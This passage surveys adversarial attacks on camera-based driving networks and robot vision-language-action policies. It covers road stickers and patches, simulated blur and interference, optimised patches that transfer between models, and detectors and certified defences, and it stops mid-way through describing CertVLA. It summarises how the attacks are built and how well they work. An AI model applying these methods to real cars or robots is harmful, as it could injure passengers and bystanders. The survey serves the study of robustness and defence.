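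The other attacks still matter even when sabotage is easy. If a stop sign is missing, the camera still records the scene accurately, and a careful designer can plan for the loss, for example with a map that records where the signs are. A pattern that makes a policy steer off a clear road is harder to plan for. It might also stay in place for longer, since passers-by would report a fallen sign sooner than a strange sticker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may benefit from being less noticeable, and object only to treating this as a strict requirement.

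Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagreed. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several networks. FGSM finds such errors, even though they make up a tiny share of all possible images. Goodfellow also wanted designers to weigh accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. In an example the paper reproduces, one defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies if all errors do equal harm. If an error under attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%.

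Another defence of worst-case research is that it can reveal faults that might also show up by accident. Gleave and colleagues recommend using adversarial opponents to find unexpected failures even where nobody is hostile. This argument is persuasive for faults with ordinary-looking triggers. A policy that falls over when its opponent lies down could meet a fallen opponent by chance, and a car that misreads one sticker may misread a harmless one. The argument is much weaker for faint pixel patterns, which an accident would be very unlikely to reproduce, as Kos and Song's comparison with random noise suggests. Gleave and colleagues' random opponents failed in You Shall Not Pass for a similar reason. After a worst-case test finds a fault, someone still has to estimate how often ordinary use would trigger it.

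### Attacks outside research

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that was caused by an adversarial example. Their search covered all kinds of AI systems, including learned controllers, but it dates from early 2023 at the latest. The database can also miss cases, because a manufacturer may not publish an incident, and investigators may attribute a crash to an ordinary malfunction if nobody looks for a pattern.

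In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reported that Russian forces were painting bold stripes on supply trucks, which experts thought was meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian attack drones. Like misleading paint on a road, the stripes are an observation attack if a learned policy uses the image, and they require no gradient. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the stripes make the trucks look unlike the images the network was trained on.

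The paint's effectiveness is unconfirmed. Humphreys expected any one design to stop working soon, because developers could retrain the network on painted trucks. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) reports that the paint has no effect on thermal cameras and makes the trucks easier for human pilots to spot. It is also unclear how much of the flying a neural network does. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. According to the same report, the operator of the Hornet, one of the drones, picks a target that AI may have flagged, and the drone then carries out the attack.

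The painted trucks are a real attempt to mislead machine vision, but the result is unknown. Neither the trucks nor the database search provides a confirmed case of a malicious observation attack on a deployed learned controller. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because so little information is available.

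## How exposed are self-driving cars?

In simulation, altered camera images have made advanced driving networks hit other vehicles, run red lights and leave their lane. The evidence from real cars is more limited. Researchers have used stickers to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane and have hidden a stop sign from one commercial car, but most of the published sign attacks they tested on commercial cars failed. How exposed a car is depends largely on what checks the network's output before the car acts on it and on whether a person is ready to take over.

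### Which cars drive end to end?

Tesla comes closest of the large carmakers to the camera-to-steering design. Elluswamy, the Tesla vice-president, has described its Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end neural network that uses cameras, without radar or lidar. Owners have to supervise it, and S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* still gives its name as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But in early 2026, Elluswamy said Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin, Texas, with no safety driver.

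Wayve, the British company behind the driving experiment of Kendall and colleagues, also builds end-to-end systems, as do Chinese carmakers such as XPeng and Li Auto. Waymo's robotaxis use more kinds of sensors. They combine a spinning lidar on the roof with radar in the bumpers and side panels to build a detailed 3D model of their surroundings, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

A jointly trained network can use lidar as well as cameras, so a car's sensors don't determine how its software is organised. A car described as "end-to-end" may or may not have a separate program that checks the network's path before the car follows it. Companies rarely describe such checks in detail, so an outsider cannot reliably rank these cars by how well they would withstand an attack.

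### How a misreading reaches the wheels

Many ordinary cars have lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, which has three separate stages. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, a conventional controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow the middle of the lane, and a final step limits how fast the steering can change.

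In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, so one altered frame could change it by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres at most. An attacker therefore has to mislead the network over a long series of frames to push the car out of its lane.

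Separate layers also let software check one layer's output before the next layer uses it. For example, software can compare a detected lane line with a stored map or with another sensor's reading. Without such a check, the controller follows a falsely detected lane as if it were real. The same error can also affect two functions. If lane centring and the lane-departure warning both rely on one lane detector, an attack that causes a false detection also keeps the warning from triggering.

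In an end-to-end network, the intermediate results are mostly long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so they are harder for other software to check. Joint training could teach the network to rely less on a camera that disagrees with the lidar, but only if the training data include such disagreements. Engineers can still check the final path and limit the steering, as they do in a layered system.

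### Two driving agents under attack

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests how two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, respond when an attack affects only their cameras. Both had done well in a public competition based on the driving simulator CARLA. They combine images from three cameras with lidar data, and the lidar readings stayed accurate in these tests.

The group simulated three kinds of attack:

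- *Blur.* Sound can disturb the motion sensors that stabilise a camera's image. The group imitated the effect by blurring the images in software.
- *Electromagnetic interference.* Signals injected into a camera's circuits can produce coloured strips across the picture. The group tested three levels of severity.
- *Ghost objects.* These are faint perturbations, calculated to make object detectors report things that aren't there. The group set ε at 4 or 8, presumably out of 255 brightness levels.

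The attacker could not access either agent's weights or query the agents. At 20 frames a second, the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit, 0.65 for each fixed object hit, 0.7 for each red light run and 0.8 for each stop sign run. A car that finishes the route but hits three vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6.

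Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives their scores under attack.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
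| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur impaired driving the most overall. Transfuser completed 65% of the route, with 11 collisions and three red-light violations. Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route, or about 104 metres. By then it had hit two objects or road users, run a red light and done 45% of its driving outside its lane.

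The blur does not exploit any particular network's weights, and anyone looking at the images would notice it. The result is therefore better evidence of how these agents cope with a badly degraded camera than of how they cope with carefully calculated perturbations. It also shows that an accurate lidar does not automatically protect a network that has learned to combine lidar and camera data.

Most of the other numbers are much less reliable. Every run used the same 1,130-metre route through one simulated town, and each setting appears to have been tested only once. Five of the 36 attacked runs scored a perfect 100, including three by Interfuser, which scored only 74.2 without an attack. Severe interference on every frame left Transfuser almost stationary, but the same interference on every fourth frame did not lower its score.

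Sahu and colleagues suggest that interference does more harm when the strips happen to cover something important. They also note that a slightly different steering or braking command can change how the surrounding traffic behaves, and that the simulator is somewhat random. Repeated clean runs would be needed to tell how much the score varies without an attack. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss, and the damage fell steadily as the blur became less frequent, a pattern the other two attacks don't show.

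They also report that ghost objects become more effective as ε rises, but the table only partly supports this. When ε increases from 4 to 8, the score falls in three of the six comparisons, stays the same in two, and rises sharply in one.

The driving score can also obscure whether a car stopped or crashed. Under severe interference on every frame, Transfuser travelled about three metres, hit nothing and scored 0.26. Under continuous blur, it had 11 collisions and scored 0.13. These outcomes would be very different for the passengers, although a stationary car can also be dangerous on a motorway.

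### What Interfuser's safety controller did

Transfuser's network predicts a series of points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Interfuser's network also predicts a map of nearby objects and information relevant to traffic rules, such as whether a light is red. A separate *safety controller* uses these predictions to limit the final commands, for instance by braking when the planned path is blocked.

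Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to this controller. Interfuser's score averaged 57 over its 18 attacked runs, about a quarter below its clean run. Transfuser's averaged 35, about two thirds below its clean run. Transfuser had 51 collisions in total and Interfuser had 13.

The pattern was reversed for red lights, with Interfuser running 12 of them under attack and Transfuser running four. One possible reason is that lidar can detect a vehicle or a pedestrian but not the colour of a traffic light. Interfuser's map of objects could still use accurate lidar data, while its reading of the lights depended on the attacked cameras. A safety controller that relies on the main network's predictions cannot correct errors in them.

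The comparison is only suggestive because the agents differ in other ways, and nobody ran Interfuser without its safety controller. The controller also slowed the car. Interfuser's clean run broke no traffic rules, but the car stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time with 74% of the route completed. In most of its attacked runs it finished the route, often after running a red light. A score of 70 under attack is close to the clean score of 74.2, even though it reflects a full route with a red-light violation rather than a cautious, unfinished one.

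### A detector for the three attacks

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², which works outside the driving agent and needs only its camera images. It compares the three cameras' overlapping views with one another and the current frame with the previous one, since both should be consistent in an ordinary scene. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers, two transformer blocks compare them, and a final layer classifies the current frame as clean or as one of the three attacks.

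The group trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of successive frames from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. AD² classified every test pair correctly. An earlier detector, CyberDet, classified 98.1% correctly with about 20 times as many weights. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per decision, compared with CyberDet's 0.26, so it should be fast enough to use in a car.

AD² got its perfect score on the same three attacks it was trained on. The group also tried an older method that looks for unusual images without being trained on attacks. It detected the blur but could not tell images with ghost objects from clean ones. A detector might likewise miss a new kind of faint attack that it was not trained on.

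The attacker in these tests also did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could search for a perturbation that misleads both the agent and AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that background noise would make it hard to shape sound or radio interference this precisely, but that argument does not apply to an attacker who can edit the images digitally.

False alarms matter too, because a car might respond to one by stopping. AD² raised none on 1,780 clean pairs. At 95% confidence, this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. Ruling out that rate would require much longer tests. The detector was not connected to a driving agent, and the choice of a safe response was left for later work.

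### Hostile traffic

Newer end-to-end networks have also done badly when another driver behaves dangerously. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested two such networks, UniAD and VAD, using traffic recorded on real roads and a generator that produced realistic camera images of each scene. After a first run to record how the network drove, a prediction model proposed 32 paths for a nearby vehicle, and the software picked a smooth, plausible path that led to an early collision with the tested car.

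Geng and colleagues report that driving scores and the share of routes completed fell sharply. The attack is mainly on the environment, since the other vehicle really is in the way, and some of these situations might defeat a careful human driver too. The result is still relevant to observation attacks, because a network is easier to attack if it already has little margin for error in ordinary-looking traffic.

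### From stickers to road patches

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is one of the earliest demonstrations of these attacks on a production car. The group placed stickers on the road, and Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system at the time, steered the car into the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* reports that the car was a Model S 75 and that the group used three stickers.

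Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. But Elon Musk praised the work on Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post, writing, "Solid work by Keen, as usual."

Tesla's answer depends entirely on an attentive driver, so it does not apply to a robotaxi without one. Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers in the test formed a false lane line on a road without lane markings, where lane centring is not designed to work. A false line on a marked road might have had much less effect.

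Tencent Keen Security Lab also switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers with an altered image. Tesla noted that the image had been on a television directly in front of the windscreen, and said this was neither realistic nor a safety issue. In a third test, which was an ordinary computer intrusion rather than an observation attack, the group broke into the car's software and steered it with a gamepad, even with Autopilot switched off. Tesla said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main weakness.

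#### Painted lines in simulation

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues studied how a fixed pattern affects a car in a closed loop. They added black lines to the road in the CARLA simulator to attack two camera-based driving networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Human drivers would probably mistake such lines for skid marks or old road markings.

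The group ran the simulator, scored each pattern by its effect on the car, and used *Bayesian optimisation* to choose the next one, all without using either network's gradients. This method builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the pattern, then tries patterns that look promising or lie in unexplored parts of the range. It suits problems with slow trials, and each run here took 20 to 40 seconds.

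The choice of score mattered a great deal. The group got better results by comparing the steering at each moment with the steering on an unaltered road and adding up the differences regardless of direction. A simpler score adds up the steering angles themselves, so that a large total to one side indicates a swerve. This can miss successful attacks because the imitation network had learned to recover from displaced starting positions. If an attack makes a car steer 10° left and the car then corrects by 10° to the right, the total is zero even if the car left its lane in between.

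Using this score, the search tested 600 patterns against the imitation network on each of three roads. On a right-hand bend, 95% of them led to a collision, compared with 7.5% on a straight road. None did on a left-hand bend, although almost all pushed the car into the opposite lane. The search chose some patterns because similar ones had done harm, so these percentages are not the chance that any given line would cause a crash.

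The group also looked at which parts of the image influenced the network's response. On the right-hand bend, the network seems to have responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier of the kind it usually encountered on left-hand bends, so it steered left.

In a further test, the attacker tried to send the car along a different route through a junction without causing an accident. The highest success rate was 26%, for making a car go straight when it should have turned right. No attempt to make a car turn left instead of going straight succeeded. Boloor and colleagues tested small driving networks that came with an early version of CARLA, so these rates are a poor guide to how vulnerable a modern car is.

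#### Road patches and a real car

Sato and colleagues attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many cars. They used a printed patch that resembles a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible. They had full access to OpenPilot's lane-detection network.

When the patch makes the car turn, the patch looks different in later frames. The group therefore used a model of the car's motion to predict its position after each steering command, worked out what the camera would see from there, and calculated one pattern for the whole sequence. With the smallest patch they compared, this method succeeded in 66% of scenarios. Drawing false lane lines succeeded in 2.5%, and expectation over transformation, which averages over random views without predicting the car's path, never succeeded.

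The main test used recordings of 80 real driving situations, with the patch added by computer. The attack counted as successful if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of drivers' average reaction time. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average. If the attack were as fast on a real road, even an attentive driver might react too late, which weakens Tesla's response to the sticker test.

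The group then tested parts of the attack physically. They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The software produced a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the planned 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions.

To test a full-sized car, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes beside its lane. They fed a recorded attack directly into the software, in place of the lane detector's output, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The test shows how the car responds once its lane detection fails, but not whether a patch would make the detection fail at that speed.

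The car's other safety features helped little. The lane-departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same lane detector. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota sets it to brake only when a crash is almost certain, to avoid sudden stops in normal driving.

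OpenPilot was the only production system tested, because it was the only one with public code. Patches made for one version of its lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. How well they would work on another company's network is unknown.

### Do sign attacks work on commercial cars?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. The attack did not require access to the car's neural network. One car is not enough to show that such attacks work in general.

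Tests that Wang and colleagues presented in 2025 give a better idea of this exposure. The group used three published attacks to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models. As noted earlier, the attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tested. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three attempts. In the original papers' tests, these attacks had transferred to unfamiliar networks less than half the time, so this car was more vulnerable to them than the average research network.

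Wang and colleagues found that the software in three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared from view, which makes signs hard to hide. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. The three cars still registered the sign and cleared it from memory only after passing the place where it had stood.

This memory affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability *q* each time. If the chances are independent, then

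probability of hiding a real sign = *q*ᵐ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

At the same success rate per attempt, *q*, an attacker is more likely to get a fake sign accepted than to hide a real one, because the fake has to fool the car only once, while hiding has to work every time. With five independent attempts and a *q* of 50%, the car accepts the fake sign 97% of the time and misses the real one 3% of the time.

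Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the published attacks with a measure based on this reasoning. Even when the attacker had access to the network's weights, the success rate of the best hiding attack fell from 87% to 45%, and the rates of the other two fell below 7%. A fake-sign attack succeeded 88% of the time with the weights and 64% of the time when it had to transfer to another network. These figures come from research networks and depend on an assumed form of memory, and the group did not test fake signs on the commercial cars. The results still suggest that studying only hidden signs could understate the risk.

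Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks. One of the four cars showed no evidence of a memory, yet all six combinations tried on it failed. The car that missed the stop sign did have a memory. Differences in training data, network design or the threshold for accepting a sign could matter more, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software to check.

The group also tested only at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun, and counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the car's display. At higher speeds a car has less time to recognise a sign, which could make hiding it easier. A sign missing from the display does not show what a self-driving car would do at the junction, where it might also have a map or see crossing traffic.

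Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which car was which. They do not report any fix. The agreement protects the companies from bad publicity and makes the weakness harder to exploit, but owners of the affected model cannot know that two printed patterns once kept it from detecting a stop sign.

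## How exposed are robots that follow camera images and verbal instructions?

A patterned square in the camera's view can make these robots fail most of their tasks in simulation, often even when the attacker calculated the pattern on a different network. The few, small tests on real robot arms suggest the same weakness. Some of these policies also do badly when a meaningless patch lies under the object they have to pick up, so the calculated pattern does not explain every failure.

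### From an image and a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs movements. The most common target of attacks is OpenVLA, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, break it down into four stages:

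- An image encoder divides the camera picture into a grid and describes each area with a list of numbers.
- A projector converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words.
- The language model processes the image areas together with the words of the instruction.
- An output stage turns the result into a movement.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe each robot movement as seven numbers. Three shift the gripper's position, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. For each shift or rotation, OpenVLA picks one of 256 possible values, and neighbouring values are nearly the same. An attack that only pushes the choice to the next value therefore barely changes the movement, whereas in Pong a switch to the next-best action can send the paddle the wrong way.

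Many newer models also take the positions of the arm's joints and an image from a camera on the robot's wrist. They output a sequence of several movements, called a *chunk*. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the model receives new images and plans again. A patch in the scene changes the images but leaves the joint readings accurate.

A *world action model* also learns to predict how the scene will change, either as images or in a compressed internal form, and uses these predictions when generating its movements.

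Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe VLA models as moving towards use in service robotics and manufacturing, but give no examples of robots that already run on them near people. (This is a different group from the 2024 one, despite the similar names.)

### Patches made with the model's weights

Wang and colleagues (2024) made some of the earliest adversarial patches for VLA models, using full access to OpenVLA's weights. Their most damaging attack pushes a movement towards the end of its permitted range farthest from the policy's original output. If the policy would output 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the attack aims for −1. They calculated each patch over many recorded scenes and varied its angle so that it would work throughout a run.

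They tested the patches on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The Long tasks have several stages. A run fails if the robot has not finished within a set number of steps. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of runs with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the strongest patch.

A simpler attack borrowed from image classifiers caused failure rates of up to 99.8%, so the special design hardly mattered here. It mattered more when the group calculated the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. In the simulated tasks, those patches caused failure rates of 100% with the special design and about 79% with the borrowed one. Several studies call this kind of test "physical", although the robot is still simulated.

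The group also tried to hold one of the seven numbers at zero. This caused failure rates of 87% to nearly 100% for six of the numbers, but only 68% for the seventh, a rotation that many tasks do not need.

Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. The group suggests that OpenVLA responds strongly to anything that resembles its own arm because it learned from a narrow range of robots and camera views. The fake ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment worked similarly.

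A printed patch had an attack success rate of just over 43% in 100 trials of a real arm grasping, placing and handling objects. That figure is hard to interpret without the arm's failure rate on the same tasks with no patch, because the policy failed almost a quarter of its simulated runs without any attack.

### Patches for models that the attacker cannot inspect

Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a single patch that transfers to models whose weights the attacker lacks. They designed it to change the model's internal description of the image as much as possible, rather than to cause a particular wrong movement. They also designed it to draw the language model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each image area when it processes the words of the instruction.

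They argue that this should transfer because two models' image descriptions are related. If the target's description is roughly a linear transformation of the substitute's, then

shift in the target ≥ σ × (shift in the substitute) − *e*

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the transformation can scale a shift, and *e* limits how much the mismatch between the models can change. If σ is 0.5, *e* is 2 and the substitute shifts by 10, the target shifts by at least 3. The group found that a linear transformation explained about 65% of the variation between two models. But the guarantee is useless if σ is close to zero. The strong correlations the group reports do not rule that out, because they describe only the directions in which the models agree best. Also, a shifted description does not always cause a wrong movement.

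The table gives success rates in simulation for patches calculated on OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster, more accurate descendant of OpenVLA. π₀ has a different design and was trained on different data.

| Target model | No patch | Patch from a model trained in simulation | Patch from a model trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
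| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π₀ | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patch transferred well within the OpenVLA family but poorly to π₀. Even the small loss on π₀ may not come from the patch's calculated pattern, since random noise had reduced OpenVLA's performance by about five percentage points in the 2024 tests. The group also ran three tasks three times each on a real robot, and the patch made every attempt fail, but these are too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

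Larger patches were also more effective. The separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models had a success rate of about 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image, and 21% when it covered 10%.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a related attack that uses a patch to disrupt the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction. An attacker can make the patch without knowing the model's architecture or which robot arm it controls. They report that the patch substantially raised failure rates on the LIBERO benchmark.

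### Patches made from a short stretch of a task

Most of these attacks assume the attacker has recordings of whole tasks, but Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 steps of a run that could last 220 to 520. The attacker could query the model and use its internal attention, but could not change the weights or command the arm. The method places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then calculates a pattern that moves attention away from the objects named in the instruction and alters the arm's path.

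With 30 steps to work from, the patch led to failure in 73% to 91% of runs, depending on the task group, compared with 33% to 83% with 10 steps. Spatial tasks were harder to disrupt, which the researchers attribute to short, constrained movements that let the robot correct small deviations before the end.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones. On the Long tasks, the failure rate was 12% under one of the older attacks, recalculated from 10 steps, but the 2024 study found a rate of 46% with no patch. The two groups must have set up or counted their runs differently.

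The real-robot test is the most informative so far. The group printed a patch, mounted it facing the camera, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, success fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. These drops are too large to be due to chance. But the group did not test a printed patch without the calculated pattern, so the results do not show how much of the loss any large, unfamiliar object would have caused.

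### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most calculated patches look like coloured noise, which a person might notice and remove. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered an ordinary picture with an image-generating model. At each step, they steered it towards making the robot carry out a chosen action, such as staying still, while keeping the image natural-looking.

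The tests included one attacker with the model's weights and another who could only submit images and instructions and see the resulting movements. The table shows failure rates in simulation. π₀-FAST is a variant of π₀ that represents its movements differently.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Altered picture, weights known | 100% | 100% |
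| Altered picture, queries only | 86% | 100% |

The unaltered picture is an important control because it alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points. The attack without access to the model's weights raised it by a further 46.5 points. A rival query-only attack produced a failure rate of 42.3%, barely higher than with the unaltered picture.

An attacker without the weights still needs prolonged access to the policy. The default search takes about 205,000 queries to find one patch, which is feasible on a private copy but would be slow and easy to notice on someone else's robot.

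In a demonstration, a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket. It froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the group removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. This shows control over one robot in one task, without a measured success rate. Other attacks may have more lasting effects, which *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies.

### One patch against five policies

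*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It covers three world action models (FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy) and two VLA models (OpenVLA-OFT and π₀), each tested in 400 simulated runs per condition, 100 in each LIBERO group.

The group calculated the patches using FastWAM's weights and used them unchanged on the other four policies. Each patch is about as wide as a dinner plate and lies flat on the table under an object that the robot has to move. Software rendered it from the fixed camera and the wrist camera, including the parts hidden behind objects. The calculation maximised the change in FastWAM's internal numbers just before they become movements. It counted any change in these numbers for the "size" version of the patch, but ignored changes that only scale them up or down for the "direction" version.

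| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised for size | Optimised for direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (weights known) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π₀ | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

These are success rates, with a sampling error of at most about five points. Learning to predict the scene did not clearly protect the world action models, since their results under attack fall between those of the two VLA models.

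Attacks transferred to π₀ much better in Liu and colleagues' tests than in those of Lu and colleagues (2025). When Liu and colleagues recalculated the older attack using FastWAM as the substitute model and put the patch under the object, π₀'s success rate fell to 49%, compared with 86% in the original simulation test. The earlier attack was therefore weak because of its substitute model and patch position, and its result is not evidence that π₀ resists attack.

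#### Moving the patch

The group also put the optimised patches at three fixed places on the table, away from the task object. Even at the most damaging place, four of the policies still succeeded 73% to 81% of the time, and π₀ succeeded about 50% of the time.

Another test used six tasks that involve two movable objects, with the patch under the second one. The robot completed the task in only 17 of 600 runs. In about 89% of the failed runs, it still handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore move the same patch to choose which object the robot will mishandle.

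Someone who can slide a patch under an object could also remove the object. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection about stop signs. A patch is more useful to an attacker who wants the robot to keep trying and to handle the object badly.

Liu and colleagues also mention *texture attacks*, which change an object's surface instead of adding a flat patch. The pattern follows the object's shape, but the attacker has to design it for that shape. The group printed its own two patches and reports that they disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates for this test.

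### Deliberate attack or unfamiliar object?

The random patch shows how much of the damage comes from simply placing something strange in the scene. On FastWAM, it lowered the success rate by 33 points, while the more effective optimised patch lowered it by 63, so more than half of the loss required no optimisation. On the other four policies, the random patch accounted for between 11% and 24% of the loss.

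The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Object group, the four policies whose weights the attacker lacked succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs with the random patch, but in only 7% to 36% with the optimised patches. This is strong evidence that the optimised pattern matters. In the Spatial group, it mattered much less for some policies. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88% of runs with the random patch and in 79% or 80% with the optimised ones. FastWAM succeeded slightly more often with one of the optimised patches (58%) than with the random one (55%).

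A patch's position alone can also do harm. A random patch under the object disrupted FastWAM more than an optimised patch at any of the other three places. The policy needs a clear view of the object and its surroundings during the grasp, so any strong pattern under the object probably makes the task harder. Separating the effect of the pattern from that of its position would also require testing random patches at the other three places.

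For a robot's owner, failures caused by unfamiliar objects may be a more urgent problem than attacks. Someone could innocently put a patterned place mat or a magazine under a cup, and Han and colleagues found that an ordinary picture was enough to make OpenVLA perform noticeably worse. Training on more varied scenes might reduce such failures, but optimised patches do more harm than random ones, which suggests that this training would not be enough to stop an attacker.

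### What a failed task says about injury

A LIBERO run fails if the robot does not complete the task in time. The robot may have frozen, missed the object, dropped it or swung its arm far from the intended path. These outcomes count equally, though some are much more likely to hurt somebody than others. A frozen arm is usually harmless, unless it is holding something hot or heavy.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of how far the arm moved off course. Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the average error in a movement as a share of the largest possible error. For one of the gripper's directions, this error was 21% under the special attack and 14.1% under the borrowed attack, yet both made the robot fail in 99.8% of runs.

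A robot can hit somebody and still finish its task. LIBERO measures task success but not the force of a collision with a person. The chance of injury depends on the arm's speed and strength, what it is holding, who is within reach, and whether a separate system limits its force or stops it. None of these attack studies reports testing such a system.

In tests on real robots, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw erratic movements during successful attacks and considered them a significant risk to people nearby. They did not report speeds or forces, so their assessment of the risk rests on observation alone. The evidence supports the claim that a patch can make an arm move wrongly, but it is not yet enough to estimate how often that would injure someone.

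### Defences built for VLA models

Simple image filters barely help. Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed or blurred each image before the model received it, and the average failure rate fell only from 81% to about 80%. The 2024 study tried four existing defences, and its attack defeated most of them. Xu and colleagues report that their own defence effectively reduced the damage from their patch in LIBERO. *RECLAIM* (2026) proposes another patch defence that uses feedback from the model's attention.

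A defence tested against known patches may still fail against a new one. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a mathematical guarantee that holds for any pattern, as long as the patch fits within a square of known size in each camera's image. The guarantee is meant to hold even if the attacker knows about the defence and changes the patch during the run.

The method covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides any patch of the permitted size completely. It works as follows:

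1. The model calculates a chunk of movements *Aᵢ* with mask *i* in place.
2. It repeats the calculation with each second mask *j* added, which gives *Aᵢⱼ*.
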